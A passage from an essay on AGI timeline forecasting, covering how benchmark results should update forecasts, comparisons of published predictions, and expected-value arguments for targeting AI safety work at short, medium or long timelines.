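This sounds like a refusal to learn from experience. If failing a test is evidence against a theory, passing it must be evidence for the theory. Someone who lowers their probability of AGI arriving soon when a model fails a test, but doesn't raise it when a model passes, is making a mistake in probability, whether or not AGI is near.

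But Sotala was comparing two different tests. When the models failed, nobody had trained them on his examples. Once he had published the list, any company could easily train a model on it, and the model could then pass without the general ability he was looking for. His "zero evidence" is right for those exact questions after that date, but not for unseen questions of the same kind. He cites a study by Xie and colleagues in which models trained on logic puzzles solved them almost perfectly but struggled with slight variations. The same training also made the models better at solving new puzzles, so even targeted practice can produce some general skill, but measuring how much requires new variations.

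Sotala wrote that he would change his mind if larger models began to generalize better at the rate they used to. This keeps his position testable, which it would not be if he used it to dismiss every success, including ones that nobody could have trained for. He had also been about 70% confident that reasoning models would not change the picture, but cut this to 30% at most after discussion in the comments. One commenter had already found that o3 solved the sliding puzzle by writing a search program, although Claude had also done this when Sotala first asked it how to approach such puzzles in general.

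He also predicted that models would keep improving on benchmarks and on mathematics and programming tasks that a program can check, but would produce few new results and generalize poorly elsewhere. The proofs of 2026 contradict his prediction about new results. Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 counts somewhat against his prediction of poor generalization, since Astra had never seen the private games, but those games still have a definite right answer. Nobody has yet shown a comparable improvement in consistent storytelling.

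### The charge of moving goalposts

People who expect AGI soon often accuse critics of naming a new requirement whenever AI meets the old one. In the 2010s, many researchers thought a machine would need real understanding to pass the Winograd schemas, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to when only common sense can settle it. GPT-4 passed, and few of those researchers concluded that it understood the world as people do.

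Gary Marcus denies that he has moved the goalposts. In *Gaslighting and reality in AI*, he accepts that developers have fixed many individual mistakes since 2019, but he sees them as symptoms of a flaw that still causes the remaining ones. Like LeCun, he thinks language models lack a world model.

A critic can reasonably keep a diagnosis of what models lack after they overcome some of the failures it was meant to explain, but a diagnosis that fits any result predicts nothing. Marcus's diagnosis does seem to predict that models will do badly in an unfamiliar world whose rules they have to discover, which ARC-AGI-3 tests. Astra recorded the objects, the rules and its unfinished plans in a shorthand it had made up for each game, and ARC Prize describes these notes as compact world models. Marcus could rightly answer that a toy world with fixed rules is far simpler than a kitchen, but his diagnosis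 should still lose some support, because before September it gave no particular reason to expect success even in toy worlds.

Some tests are meant to be replaced as AI improves. ARC Prize calls the gap between AI and people "definitionally a moving target" and builds each new test out of whatever AI still can't do. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), written before the games came out, describes the aim as tasks that are "easy for humans, hard for AI". So a fourth version won't by itself show that AGI is far away, just as Astra's success on the third doesn't show that AGI has arrived. ARC Prize said at the launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, so its refusal to call Astra AGI is consistent. We would learn more if ARC Prize tried and failed to find new tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI.

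When AI passes a critic's test, the critic can honestly conclude that the test was bad, and is often right. But they should also admit that they had expected the test to be harder for AI, and trust their next test a little less.

### Five closures or one unseen test

How far a run of closed gaps should move a forecast depends on how much more likely gaps are to close if current methods are enough for AGI than if they aren't. Suppose a gap that critics name has a 90% chance of closing within three years if current methods are enough. If they aren't, the chance might still be 70%, because companies can train specifically for whatever critics name. Each such closure then multiplies the odds that current methods are enough by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29. Five closures multiply them by 1.29⁵, or about 3.5, which would move someone who began at 25% to 54%.

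That is a substantial change, but a single failure nearly cancels it. A gap that stays open for the whole three years multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.3, or one third, so five closures and one such failure together multiply them by only 1.2. It therefore matters whether people count the gaps that didn't close. Each gap also needs a deadline, because without one an optimist can always say that an open gap just hasn't closed yet.

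The factor of 3.5 also depends on the five closures being independent. If training models to reason closed all five gaps, the closures are closer to a single piece of evidence, and the right factor is nearer to 1.3.

Suppose someone designs a test of an ability that current methods might lack and keeps it secret until the model is finished. They give the model a 70% chance of passing if current methods are enough and a 20% chance if they aren't. One pass multiplies the odds that current methods are enough by 0.7/0.2 = 3.5, as much as the five closures did. Raising the probability from 25% to 75% would take two passes on separate tests of this kind, or nine closures in a row.

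The secrecy does most of the work. Suppose that a model whose developers trained it for the test passes 90% of the time under either hypothesis. The value of a pass then depends on how likely such training is:

| Chance that the developers trained for the test | Factor by which a pass multiplies the odds | New probability, starting from 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.5 | 54% |
| 20% | 2.2 | 42% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 33% |
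| 100% | 1 | 25% |

The last row corresponds to Sotala's "zero evidence". The probabilities are illustrative, but the factor falls quickly for any reasonable choice.

Both sides should fix the test before the model exists and keep it out of training. Fixing it includes choosing the harness, the passing score and the deadline, and writing down how likely a pass would be under each hypothesis. Otherwise they can argue afterwards about whether 62.7% or 99.9% was the real result, and each can claim to have expected it.

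By this rule, LeCun's table is weak evidence, and the later scores on ARC-AGI-2 are not much better. ARC-AGI-3 is considerably stronger evidence because ARC Prize finished the private games before Astra existed and made them unlike the public ones. But OpenAI had known the format for months and had a strong incentive to score well. ARC Prize tries to rank only models that haven't been specially prepared for the test, but it can't inspect what a company has trained on. A reader who thinks there is a 20% chance that OpenAI trained Astra on many similar games would use the table's second row.

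Epoch's unsolved problems are even harder to spoil, because nobody has answers to train a model on. But they are a less useful test of whether current methods are enough for AGI, because AI is already so strong in mathematics that both sides expect it to solve more of them. A forecaster learns most from a secret test of something the two sides disagree about, such as whether an agent gets better over six months in a real job. By the time that test ends, though, the company will probably have released a newer model.

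## Turn the arguments into a probability distribution

Most of the arguments so far bear on whether current methods are enough for AGI or whether researchers still have to find new ideas. A forecaster can estimate a probability for each case and combine the two. Suppose AGI has an 85% chance of arriving within ten years if current methods suffice and a 20% chance if they don't. If *q* is the probability that they suffice, the overall chance is

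0.85 × *q* + 0.2 × (1 − *q*) = 0.2 + 0.65*q*

Someone who is 30% sure that current methods suffice gets a probability of about 40%, someone who is 60% sure gets 59%, and someone who is 90% sure gets 79%. To reach 80%, a person would have to be 92% sure.

These inputs are illustrative. The 20% is the earlier figure for one to five missing ideas, assuming one is found per decade. The 85% allows for wars, long pauses and engineering delays. The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at 60%, 85% and 20%.

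| Input | Range | Chance of AGI within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that current methods suffice | 30% to 90% | 40% to 79% |
| Chance within ten years if they do | 70% to 95% | 50% to 65% |
| Chance within ten years if new ideas are needed | 10% to 40% | 55% to 67% |

Over these ranges, the belief about current methods matters far more than the other two inputs, unless AI provides a very large speed-up in research. If AI doubled the rate at which researchers find fundamental ideas, the chance in the last row would be 40%. If AI made that rate five times as high from today, the chance would be 82%, and the total would pass 80% even for someone who thought current methods were hopeless. But the evidence on AI research seemed to support about a 20% chance of a fivefold speed-up, which raises the chance in the last row only to 32% and the total from 59% to 64%.

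The mixture also gives a distribution over dates. The table below assumes that if current methods suffice, the annual chance of AGI is a constant 17%, which comes to 85% over ten years. Compute growth is expected to slow around 2030, which would shift some of this probability to earlier years.

| Belief that current methods suffice | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 50 years | Years until the chance reaches 50% |
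|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25% | 40% | 57% | 88% | 15.5 |
| 60% | 41% | 59% | 74% | 93% | 7.1 |
| 90% | 56% | 79% | 92% | 98% | 4.2 |

In the middle row, AGI probably arrives within ten years, but there is a one-in-four chance that it takes more than twenty. In the last row, the probability of AGI within ten years is slightly below 80%, but the row still counts as a confident short timeline because the probability within five years is more than half. On these assumptions, 78% certainty about current methods is enough to pass the five-year test.

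Few researchers seem to be that sure. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers online in early October. Fifty-two per cent said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 26% said current methods might be enough, and 19% said they are enough. If we treat these shares as probabilities and count "might" as half, current methods have about a 33% chance of sufficing, and the formula then gives 41%.

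The same researchers expect AGI much sooner than that calculation implies. Twenty-two per cent said it already exists, and another 44% expected it within five years. At least 18% must therefore have said both that AGI needs a breakthrough and that it already exists or will within five years. Some may have been inconsistent. Others may expect breakthroughs far more often than once a decade, and for them the third input matters most.

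### Published forecasts

Comparing published forecasts requires checking which event each one covers. Metaculus, a site where anyone can enter a forecast, has questions about two kinds of AI. A "weakly general" system has to pass a fixed list of tests, including a simple Turing test and an old video game. A "general" system has to pass a harder list, including assembling a model car.

| Forecaster | What arrives | Forecast | Condition |
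|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project (August 2026) | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 50% by about the start of 2029 | Development goes as fast as is technically feasible |
| Brendan Halstead, AI Futures Project (August 2026) | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 | The same |
| Metaculus (October 2026) | "Weakly general" AI | 50% by September 2027, 75% by November 2029 | None |
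| Metaculus (October 2026) | "General" AI | 50% by November 2030, 75% by October 2036 | None |
| Todd, 80,000 Hours (October 2026) | AI with transformative effects | 40% in the next few years, 30% later but before 2036, 30% for everything else | No major pause |
| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters (spring 2026) | AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 50% by 2047 | Most of the panel agrees before 2100 that it exists |
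| Forecasting Research Institute's experts (spring 2026) | The same | 50% by 2050 | The same |
| AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts (2023) | Unaided AI that does every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2047 | Science continues without major disruption |

The Metaculus forecasters meet the five-year test for a confident short timeline because their median for general AI is four years away. But a system could pass every test on the list and still be unable to do most jobs, so the same forecasters might give a later date for AGI in the ordinary sense. Todd's figures add up to 70% before 2036, which falls short of 80%. 80,000 Hours adds that each of these figures can easily move by 25 percentage points depending on the day.

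The Forecasting Research Institute's dates assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median panellist gave this an 80% chance. Since the conditional median date is 2050, the unconditional chance by that year is roughly 40% (0.8 × 0.5), and the panel's unconditional median is later than 2050.

Several short timelines have shortened further since these forecasts. On 5 November, METR published its report from inside Anthropic. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), METR attributed most of the company's faster progress to help from AI models. Kokotajlo then said the intelligence explosion seemed to be coming in 2027 after all. Speaking for himself, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher on OpenAI's board, saw "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of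 people or overthrows the government.

Zvi Mowshowitz thinks some of these people have overreacted. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, he puts the chance that AI able to fully automate AI research arrives in 2027 at a bit less than 50%, and disagrees with the AI Futures Project, which he takes to be above 50%. Barring a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He also says it is a clear mistake to consider superintelligence in 2027 practically impossible.

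### How the forecasts have moved

Forecasts have shortened greatly over ten years, but not steadily. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* collects the past views of Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland. In 2018, Kokotajlo's answers to related questions implied a median of roughly 2070. By November 2020, his median was 2030.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
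|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Between 2021 and April 2025, Lifland moved his forecast 29 years earlier. By the end of 2025, he had pushed it back out by almost four years. His reasons included corrections to the group's model and evidence that AI tools had slowed programmers down. In 2026, he and Kokotajlo moved their forecasts earlier again because coding agents had improved faster than they expected.

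Metaculus followed a similar path. In August 2025, the median forecast for its question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2027. The median moved to October 2027 by October 2025 and to June 2028 by June 2026. It had moved 14 months later in ten months, while coding agents became useful to most programmers. By late October 2026, it had jumped back to September 2027.

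The drift may be partly because someone has to run and document the listed tests before the question can resolve. The October forecast also put a quarter of the probability before 23 September, which had already passed. Some forecasters may have thought that an existing system would qualify, but many had probably not updated their answers. The date for general AI is more informative. It moved from June 2033 to November 2030 in a year, and the date by which forecasters give it a 75% chance moved from 2045 to 2036.

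If forecasters can predict which way they will revise next, they should make the revision now. Mowshowitz criticizes people for not doing this, using November as his example. Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were progressing, so he thinks people should have updated months before METR confirmed part of what the companies had said.

### Who has been right so far

No one can score forecasts of AGI yet, but some shorter-term AI predictions can now be checked. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. Most of what they predicted would happen in six months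 happened in six to 18.

The Forecasting Research Institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. *AI 2027* overestimated it. By its own grading in August, AI had progressed 70–90% as fast as in the scenario.

This is a good reason to move the Institute's dates earlier, but it doesn't show by how much. Eighteen months is a short record, and anyone who habitually predicts fast progress will score well during a fast period. The scored predictions are mostly about benchmarks and revenue. A sceptic who underestimated AI's progress on a mathematics benchmark may still be right that AI will be slow to learn on the job. Superforecasters earned their reputation on geopolitical questions, where assuming that little will change usually works, but that assumption leads to large errors when a quantity doubles every few months.

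In January 2025, Dario Amodei forecast that powerful AI would come in two or three years. Applying Todd's rule of thumb, which multiplies the predicted time by one to three, gives a range from 2027 to early 2034. The rule is based on six-month predictions, so it may not work for longer ones, but it offers a way to use a company leader's forecast while allowing for its bias.

### How far to defer

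AI company leaders know things that outsiders don't, but they also have to raise money and recruit staff. Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the chance at around 6%. Its author had to supply the definition used for that estimate because Anthropic's prediction was too vague to score, but he still gives the company some credit for making a prediction.

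Selection also affects researchers with no financial interest. People who think AGI is near are more likely to join an AI company or work on AI safety, so those fields would contain many people with short timelines even if AGI were far away. Lifland used to discount their opinions for this reason. In 2021, his median was 2060, but he abandoned that forecast within about a year, after he and other forecasters badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks. Selection is a good reason to give these groups' opinions less weight, but not a reason to believe that AGI is far away.

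The *Q1 2026 timelines update* suggests asking what we would conclude if nobody at the AI companies expected an automated coder by 2029. That would be a good reason to think it won't arrive by then, so hearing some researchers predict that it will must be at least a slight reason to think so. Suppose there is a 90% chance of hearing such predictions if the automated coder is coming by 2029 and a 70% chance if it isn't. Someone who thought the chance of it arriving by 2029 was 50% should then raise that to 56% after hearing them.

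The weight of these opinions also depends on how independent they are. Mother Jones describes the researchers who worry most about AI takeover as a small world, and notes that Christiano is married to Ajeya Cotra of METR, whose warnings that month were also severe. Many of the people who revised their timelines in November did so after reading the same report, from which Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence, so ten such revisions are much closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

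One commenter on Toby Ord's essay about uncertain timelines publishes probabilities close to what he would believe without deferring to others, to limit double counting. If everyone published the view they reached after deferring, each person would count the others' opinions again, and the group would become more confident without learning anything.

Even close colleagues with the same data can disagree for years. In August, a commenter on the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* pointed out that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's AGI forecasts had not moved closer together, although Kokotajlo's median was less than two and a half years away. Lifland called this somewhat concerning. The two share a model and regularly discuss its inputs, so much of the gap must come from judgements that the published evidence doesn't settle.

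An 80% chance of AGI within ten years is hard to reach if you give much weight to forecasters who disagree. Someone who gives a quarter of the weight to forecasters who put the chance at 30% needs the others to average 97% to reach 80% overall. A reader who has checked the arguments for later dates and found them weak can give those forecasters less weight, but their disagreement alone isn't a good reason to do so.

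### Ord's case for a broad distribution

Ord thinks most people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. His first reason is that well-informed people with different kinds of expertise give very different dates, and someone with a narrow range has to assume that few of them see things more clearly. His second reason is that the experts' own distributions are broad, even those of people famous for short timelines.

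His main example is Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 for AI that matches top experts. The most likely single year was 2028, but the chance of arrival by then was only 27%. The median was 2030, and the middle 80% of the distribution ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord divides it by US presidential terms:

| Term in which AI matches top experts | Probability |
|---|---|
| Present term, to January 2029 | 28% |
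| Next term, to January 2033 | 35% |
| The one after, to January 2037 | 13% |
| Later | 24% |

Ord imagines a policymaker who hears this and concludes that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen. Ord thinks this conclusion gives the forecast too little credit but summarizes it much better than "four years" does. His own forecast is for AI that could take over the world if misaligned and is doubling the pace of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and the middle 80% of his distribution runs from three to 100 years away. He gives such AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years.

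But Kokotajlo's distribution can be very broad and still put most of its probability in the next ten years. The first three rows add up to 76% by January 2037, and he has moved his median earlier since giving those figures, so his present figure is probably above 80%. The range is wide mainly because of its late tail. Moving the end of the range from 2050 to 2195, about where he puts it for superintelligence, would lengthen the range by 145 years without changing the probability of AGI by 2037.

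Ord's and Kokotajlo's distributions have a similar shape and differ mainly in where the middle lies, so the breadth of a distribution doesn't settle whether a confident short timeline is reasonable. Ord is most persuasive when he argues against naming a single year. His argument from disagreement also counts against putting 80% on AGI within ten years, but its force depends on how much weight people who expect AGI later deserve.

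### Common errors

Newspapers often report a forecast as a date. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, it gave 2027 as the most likely year, while Kokotajlo's median was 2028. The following winter, the Guardian and several other outlets compared that most likely year with the output of the group's new model. They also mistook the output, which used Lifland's inputs, for Kokotajlo's view. Kokotajlo's own median had moved by two or three years. Ord expects more confusion in 2027, because many people think they can start complaining that nothing has happened once the named year arrives.

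Combining forecasts that use different definitions can produce contradictions. The median Metaculus forecasts are September 2027 for weakly general AI and a further 28 months for the first superintelligence. Adding them puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the site's forecast for the first general AI. Different people answered the questions, and adding medians gives the median of the total only when the distributions have certain shapes.

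A forecast that doesn't define AGI is even harder to use. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, examines the *State of AI Report 2026*, whose last prediction for the coming year is simply "AGI 2027". The report grades its ten previous predictions, rating two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. The AGI prediction can't be graded in the same way unless the report first defines what would count as AGI.

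Someone who has no idea whether current methods suffice, and so puts the chance that they do at 50%, gets a 53% chance of AGI within ten years from the mixture. To get a low number, they need a positive reason to doubt current methods and to expect new ideas to take a long time. People also treat ignorance as if it were enough to expect AGI late. Ord compares officials who pick whichever plausible timeline suits them to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

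The opposite temptation is to count related arguments as separate ones. The AI Futures Project predicts when the automated coder will arrive in three ways, using time horizons, coding uplift and revenue. For uplift, Kokotajlo assumes that the extra productivity coders get from AI doubles every five months. Going from 2x uplift to 20x means this extra productivity grows from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. That puts the automated coder in mid-2028. The other two methods give similar dates, which made him slightly more confident.

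The agreement makes errors in any one measure less worrying. But all three methods assume the same growth in compute and the same improvement in AI, and the same people chose their inputs. The group admits it may have been biased towards confirming its views, though it mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing the inputs. Halstead, by contrast, lowered the model's probabilities to allow for whatever it leaves out, from 70% to 60% for an automated coder by January 2030 and from nearly 90% to 80% for one by January 2035.

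Double counting alone can turn an open question into a confident forecast. Suppose someone starts with a 30% probability of early arrival and thinks each of the three methods doubles the odds. Treating the methods as independent raises the probability to 77%, but if they are one argument made in three ways, the odds should double only once, which gives 46%.

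## Compare the value of safety work in short and long timelines

The most likely date for AGI isn't always the best one to prepare for. The value of preparing for a scenario is its probability multiplied by its leverage, which is how much good a unit of effort does if that scenario comes true. If a research team would do three times as much good in a scenario with a 20% chance as in one with a 50% chance, it should prepare for the less likely one, because 3 × 20% is more than 1 × 50%. In *What timelines to act on*, Oscar Delaney points out that leverage has received far less attention than probability.

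### Why effort may count for more if AGI comes early

If AGI comes early, fewer people will have had time to work on making it safe, so each person's work should matter more. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt 2015) expresses this argument as a formula. Nobody knows how hard the problem is, even to within a factor of ten, so Cotton-Barratt assumes that the chance of solving it rises by the same amount each time total effort doubles. An extra unit of effort then raises the chance in proportion to 1/*x*, where *x* is all the effort the problem will receive before the deadline. A later deadline makes *x* larger, so each extra unit raises the chance by less.

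Cotton-Barratt compared the value of safety work for AI arriving within 20 years and AI arriving in 20 to 70 years, using estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. By their median estimates, early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, present-day work was 1.5 times as relevant to early arrival as to late arrival, and the late problem would eventually receive ten times as much effort as the early one. Work on the early problem was therefore about three times as valuable (0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3), even though early arrival was much less likely. But the researchers' estimates of the ratio of effort ranged from 1.4 to 30. At 1.4, work on the early problem would have been less than half as valuable as work on the late one.

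The result reverses for work that mainly attracts more people. In Cotton-Barratt's second model, adding 1% to the work done so far keeps the total 1% higher from then on. This raises the chance of success by the same amount whether the total is large or small, so a late deadline no longer makes the effort less valuable. It's still easier to add 1% to a problem that has received little work. The median estimate was that the late problem had received three times as much work, which makes work on the early one 0.22 × 3 = 0.66 times as valuable as work on the late one. He expects the truth to lie between the two models.

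His early period ends in 2035. Anyone who now gives AGI an even chance of arriving by then would replace 0.22 with at least 1, which strengthens the case for working on early scenarios. But far more people prepare for early arrival now than in 2015, so that work is less neglected.

An early AGI would also be easier to plan for. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *What considerations influence whether I have more influence* notes that we have a good idea which companies would build it, and that some people who care about safety already work there. A later AGI might come from a national government or a company less sympathetic to safety. Delaney adds that if a later AGI comes from a different kind of AI after a long slump, it is less clear what anyone should do about it now.

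Early arrival is probably more dangerous too, since companies and governments would have had less time to prepare. Suppose AGI has a 25% chance of arriving early, a 45% chance of arriving in the middle period and a 30% chance of arriving late, and that the chance of catastrophe in each case is 40%, 10% and 5%. The total risk is 10 + 4.5 + 1.5 = 16%, and more than 60% of it comes from the early period. Delaney calls this the firefighting argument. But even if most of the risk comes from early arrival, an extra worker may not be able to reduce it much.

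### Forethought's three scenarios

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Mia Taylor, argues that such comparisons leave out how good the future would be if the effort succeeded. MacAskill and Taylor compare three dates for the full automation of AI research, which may come before AGI.

| AI research fully automated by the end of | Likely leader | State of the world | Progress afterwards |
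|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 (short) | One of today's leading US companies | Much like today's, with little use of AI outside software and no binding treaty | Very fast, mainly through better software |
| 2035 (medium) | Probably the US, perhaps through a new company or a government project, but possibly China | Used to AI at today's level or better, perhaps after a slump | Slower |
| 2045 (long) | The US or China, about equally likely | AI deeply built into the economy, and 20 more years of safety research | Probably slower still |

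They expect slower progress if automation comes late, because AI can improve itself in several ways and the quickest will probably come first. Early automation will probably work through better software, which takes effect much faster than new chip designs or factories. Late automation would also suggest that improvements in AI are hard to make, which should slow later progress too.

MacAskill and Taylor expect the risk of AI takeover to be lower on longer timelines, because slower progress gives institutions more warning and gives safety researchers more time to use roughly human-level AI that people still control. Their main doubt is that today's models may be unusually safe, because they learn a great deal about human values from text, whereas a later kind of AI might learn mostly by winning strategy games.

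### Survival and the value of what survives

Let *p* be the chance of avoiding AI takeover, and *v* the value of the future if people avoid it. MacAskill and Taylor measure *v* on a scale from 0, the value of a future after AI takeover, to 1, the best future people could achieve. The future is then worth *p* × *v* on average, and a small effort can improve it in two ways:

gain = (increase in *p*) × *v* + *p* × (increase in *v*)

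Safety work can have takeover impact, by raising the chance of avoiding AI takeover (*p*), or trajectory impact, by raising the value of the future if takeover is avoided (*v*). Work on controlling AI mostly raises *p*, while work to stop a small group from using AI to seize power, or to help a society work out what is true, mostly raises *v*. A one-point reduction in takeover risk is worth twice as much if the future without takeover is twice as good, but people who compare timelines usually consider only how much they could raise *p*.

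Each of them estimated *v* by guessing four probabilities for each scenario and multiplying them together. Each probability assumes that AI does not take over and that the conditions in the rows above it hold.

| Condition for a very good future | Taylor: 2027, 2035, 2045 | MacAskill: 2027, 2035, 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| No group of fewer than 20 people controls nearly all resources | 76%, 80%, 75% | 80.1%, 86.5%, 80.1% |
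| No other catastrophe, such as a war or an engineered pandemic | 97%, 96%, 95% | 98.5%, 97%, 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values have power | 57%, 65%, 55% | 16%, 19.5%, 13.7% |
| Those people reflect well and can bargain with others | 50%, 55%, 40% | 34.5%, 41.6%, 40.1% |
| Value of the future, as published | 0.21, 0.27, 0.14 | 0.044, 0.068, 0.043 |

Dividing the values gives the note's main estimate, which is that the future is worth about 30–50% more on medium timelines than on short ones (29% for Taylor and 54% for MacAskill), and about 55–90% more than on long ones (93% for Taylor and 58% for MacAskill).

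Taylor's first row shows why the middle date, 2035, does best. She gives China a 10%, 30% and 50% chance of gaining a decisive lead over all its rivals in the 2027, 2035 and 2045 scenarios, and the US an 85%, 55% and 35% chance. She thinks a Chinese lead would end in extreme concentration of power half the time. An American lead would do so 22% of the time in 2027, when events move fastest, but only 10% in 2035 and 7% in 2045. The total risk is therefore 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.85 × 0.22 = 24% in 2027, 20.5% in 2035 and 27% in 2045. Waiting makes an American coup less likely but a Chinese lead more likely.

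However, the first row accounts for little of the difference in value. Between 2027 and 2035, it raises Taylor's estimate by 5% and MacAskill's by 8%. The rows about values and reflection raise Taylor's by 14% and 10%, and MacAskill's by 22% and 21%. Power in the hands of 100 people would count in the third row, so concentration of power matters more than the first row alone would indicate. Still, most of the advantage of 2035 comes from judgements about people's values and how well they will reflect, which are very hard to check.

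The arithmetic also contains a mistake. Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not 0.14. With the correct figure, she values the future on medium timelines 75% more than on long ones, not 93% more, and the order of the scenarios stays the same.

MacAskill and Taylor call their note rough and many of their inputs "illegible guesses". They initially expected longer timelines to lead to better futures, but changed their minds when they thought through China's growing influence. They say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily put short timelines first. They are more confident that *v* belongs in the calculation. Their similar ratios are weak support, because they discussed the arguments with each other. Their absolute values differ by a factor of three to five.

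### Why researchers and funders get different answers

On these figures, someone trying to prevent AI takeover should focus on the 2027 scenario only if they can reduce the risk by 30–50% more in it than in the 2035 scenario, leaving aside how likely each is. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers could plausibly do this. They can start immediately, and a short timeline leaves no time to train many more people like them.

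Money is harder to use quickly, because an organisation can't usefully spend tens of billions of dollars in a year or two if it first has to find staff and projects. By 2035, a funder could have built up new organisations gradually. It might also be able to pay for large numbers of AI systems to do research, without having to recruit or train staff. MacAskill and Taylor therefore think funders should target scenarios closer to 2035. They published in January 2026, nearly a year ago, so the 2027 scenario now leaves even less time to spend money well.

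A funder's resources can also grow. The effective altruism movement, which pays for a lot of AI safety work, has grown by 10–25% a year. From 2027 to 2035, those rates would multiply its resources by 2.1 to 6. But governments and other donors would probably spend more as well, so each dollar would prevent less harm.

Funders can aim at 2035 and still spend before then. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* models a philanthropist whose capital grows and whose spending on research and influence has diminishing returns. A "fire alarm" may also sound shortly before AGI, and the philanthropist would then want to spend everything left. Even with these reasons to save, the paper concludes that funders should probably spend more now.

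MacAskill and Taylor tentatively favour the 2045 timeline for work that improves the future after people have avoided takeover, because that work only matters if people do avoid it. They aren't sure whether such work would achieve more by then, since people would understand the dangers better but the safety community would probably have less influence over whoever was building AI.

This recommendation can change once we account for how likely each scenario is. Suppose the chance of avoiding takeover is 60% in the short scenario, 75% in the medium one and 85% in the long one, and that effort can raise *v* equally in each. If the scenarios have probabilities of 25%, 45% and 30%, multiplying each probability by the chance of avoiding takeover gives 0.15, 0.34 and 0.26. The medium scenario is therefore the best target, even though the long one has the highest leverage.

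### A worked example

Suppose a large research programme can prepare for one of three scenarios, and would reduce the risk of takeover by 1.6 percentage points on a short timeline, 1.0 on a medium one and 0.5 on a long one. The relative values below are close to the middle of Forethought's ranges, with the short scenario set to 1.

| Scenario | Probability | Risk reduction (points) | Relative value of the future | Leverage | Probability × leverage |
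|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.25 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.40 |
| Medium | 0.45 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.63 |
| Long | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.12 |

Safety work has the most leverage in the short scenario, but its expected value is highest in the medium scenario, which is nearly twice as likely. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Change | Short | Medium | Long |
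|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.12 |
| The future is equally valuable in all three | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Probabilities of 35%, 35% and 30% | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| Risk reduction of 2.6 points on a short timeline | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.12 |
| Risk reduction of 0.8 points on a short timeline, as a funder might expect | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.12 |

The short scenario comes out ahead if its probability rises above about 33% and the extra probability comes from the medium scenario. If the probabilities stay the same, it comes out ahead only if the programme is more than two and a half times as effective at reducing risk in the short scenario as in the medium one. Even without Forethought's adjustment for the value of the future, the medium scenario is narrowly ahead in this example.

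The comparison also depends on the boundaries between scenarios. The medium scenario gets 45% because it covers many possible years. If half of that probability belongs to about 2031 and half to about 2037, and a project can prepare for only one of them, each is worth about 0.32, less than the short scenario's 0.40. Cotton-Barratt suggests drawing the line where the best strategies start to differ. Otherwise a forecaster can make almost any scenario come out ahead by choosing how many years it covers.

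tlevin (2026), in *Timelines to what?*, used a similar method and favoured the short scenario. It starts with the importance of the decisions people will make in each period, instead of the probability of AGI. Some of the most important decisions may come years after AI research is automated. Following Ryan Greenblatt, the essay puts 15% of the importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. It then assumes that effort has three times as much leverage before 2029 as in the two middle periods, and a third as much after 2036.

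| Period | Share of importance | Multiplied by leverage of 3, 1, 1 and 1/3 | With leverage of 1.5, 1, 1 and 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 44% | 24% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 24% | 27% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 13% | 28% |

The multipliers in the third column make the years before 2029 by far the best target. They come from a 2024 survey that asked a slightly different question, and *Timelines to what?* says they may be completely wrong. With the milder multipliers in the last column, the four periods are nearly equal, with the years after 2036 slightly ahead.

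### Greenblatt's case for short timelines

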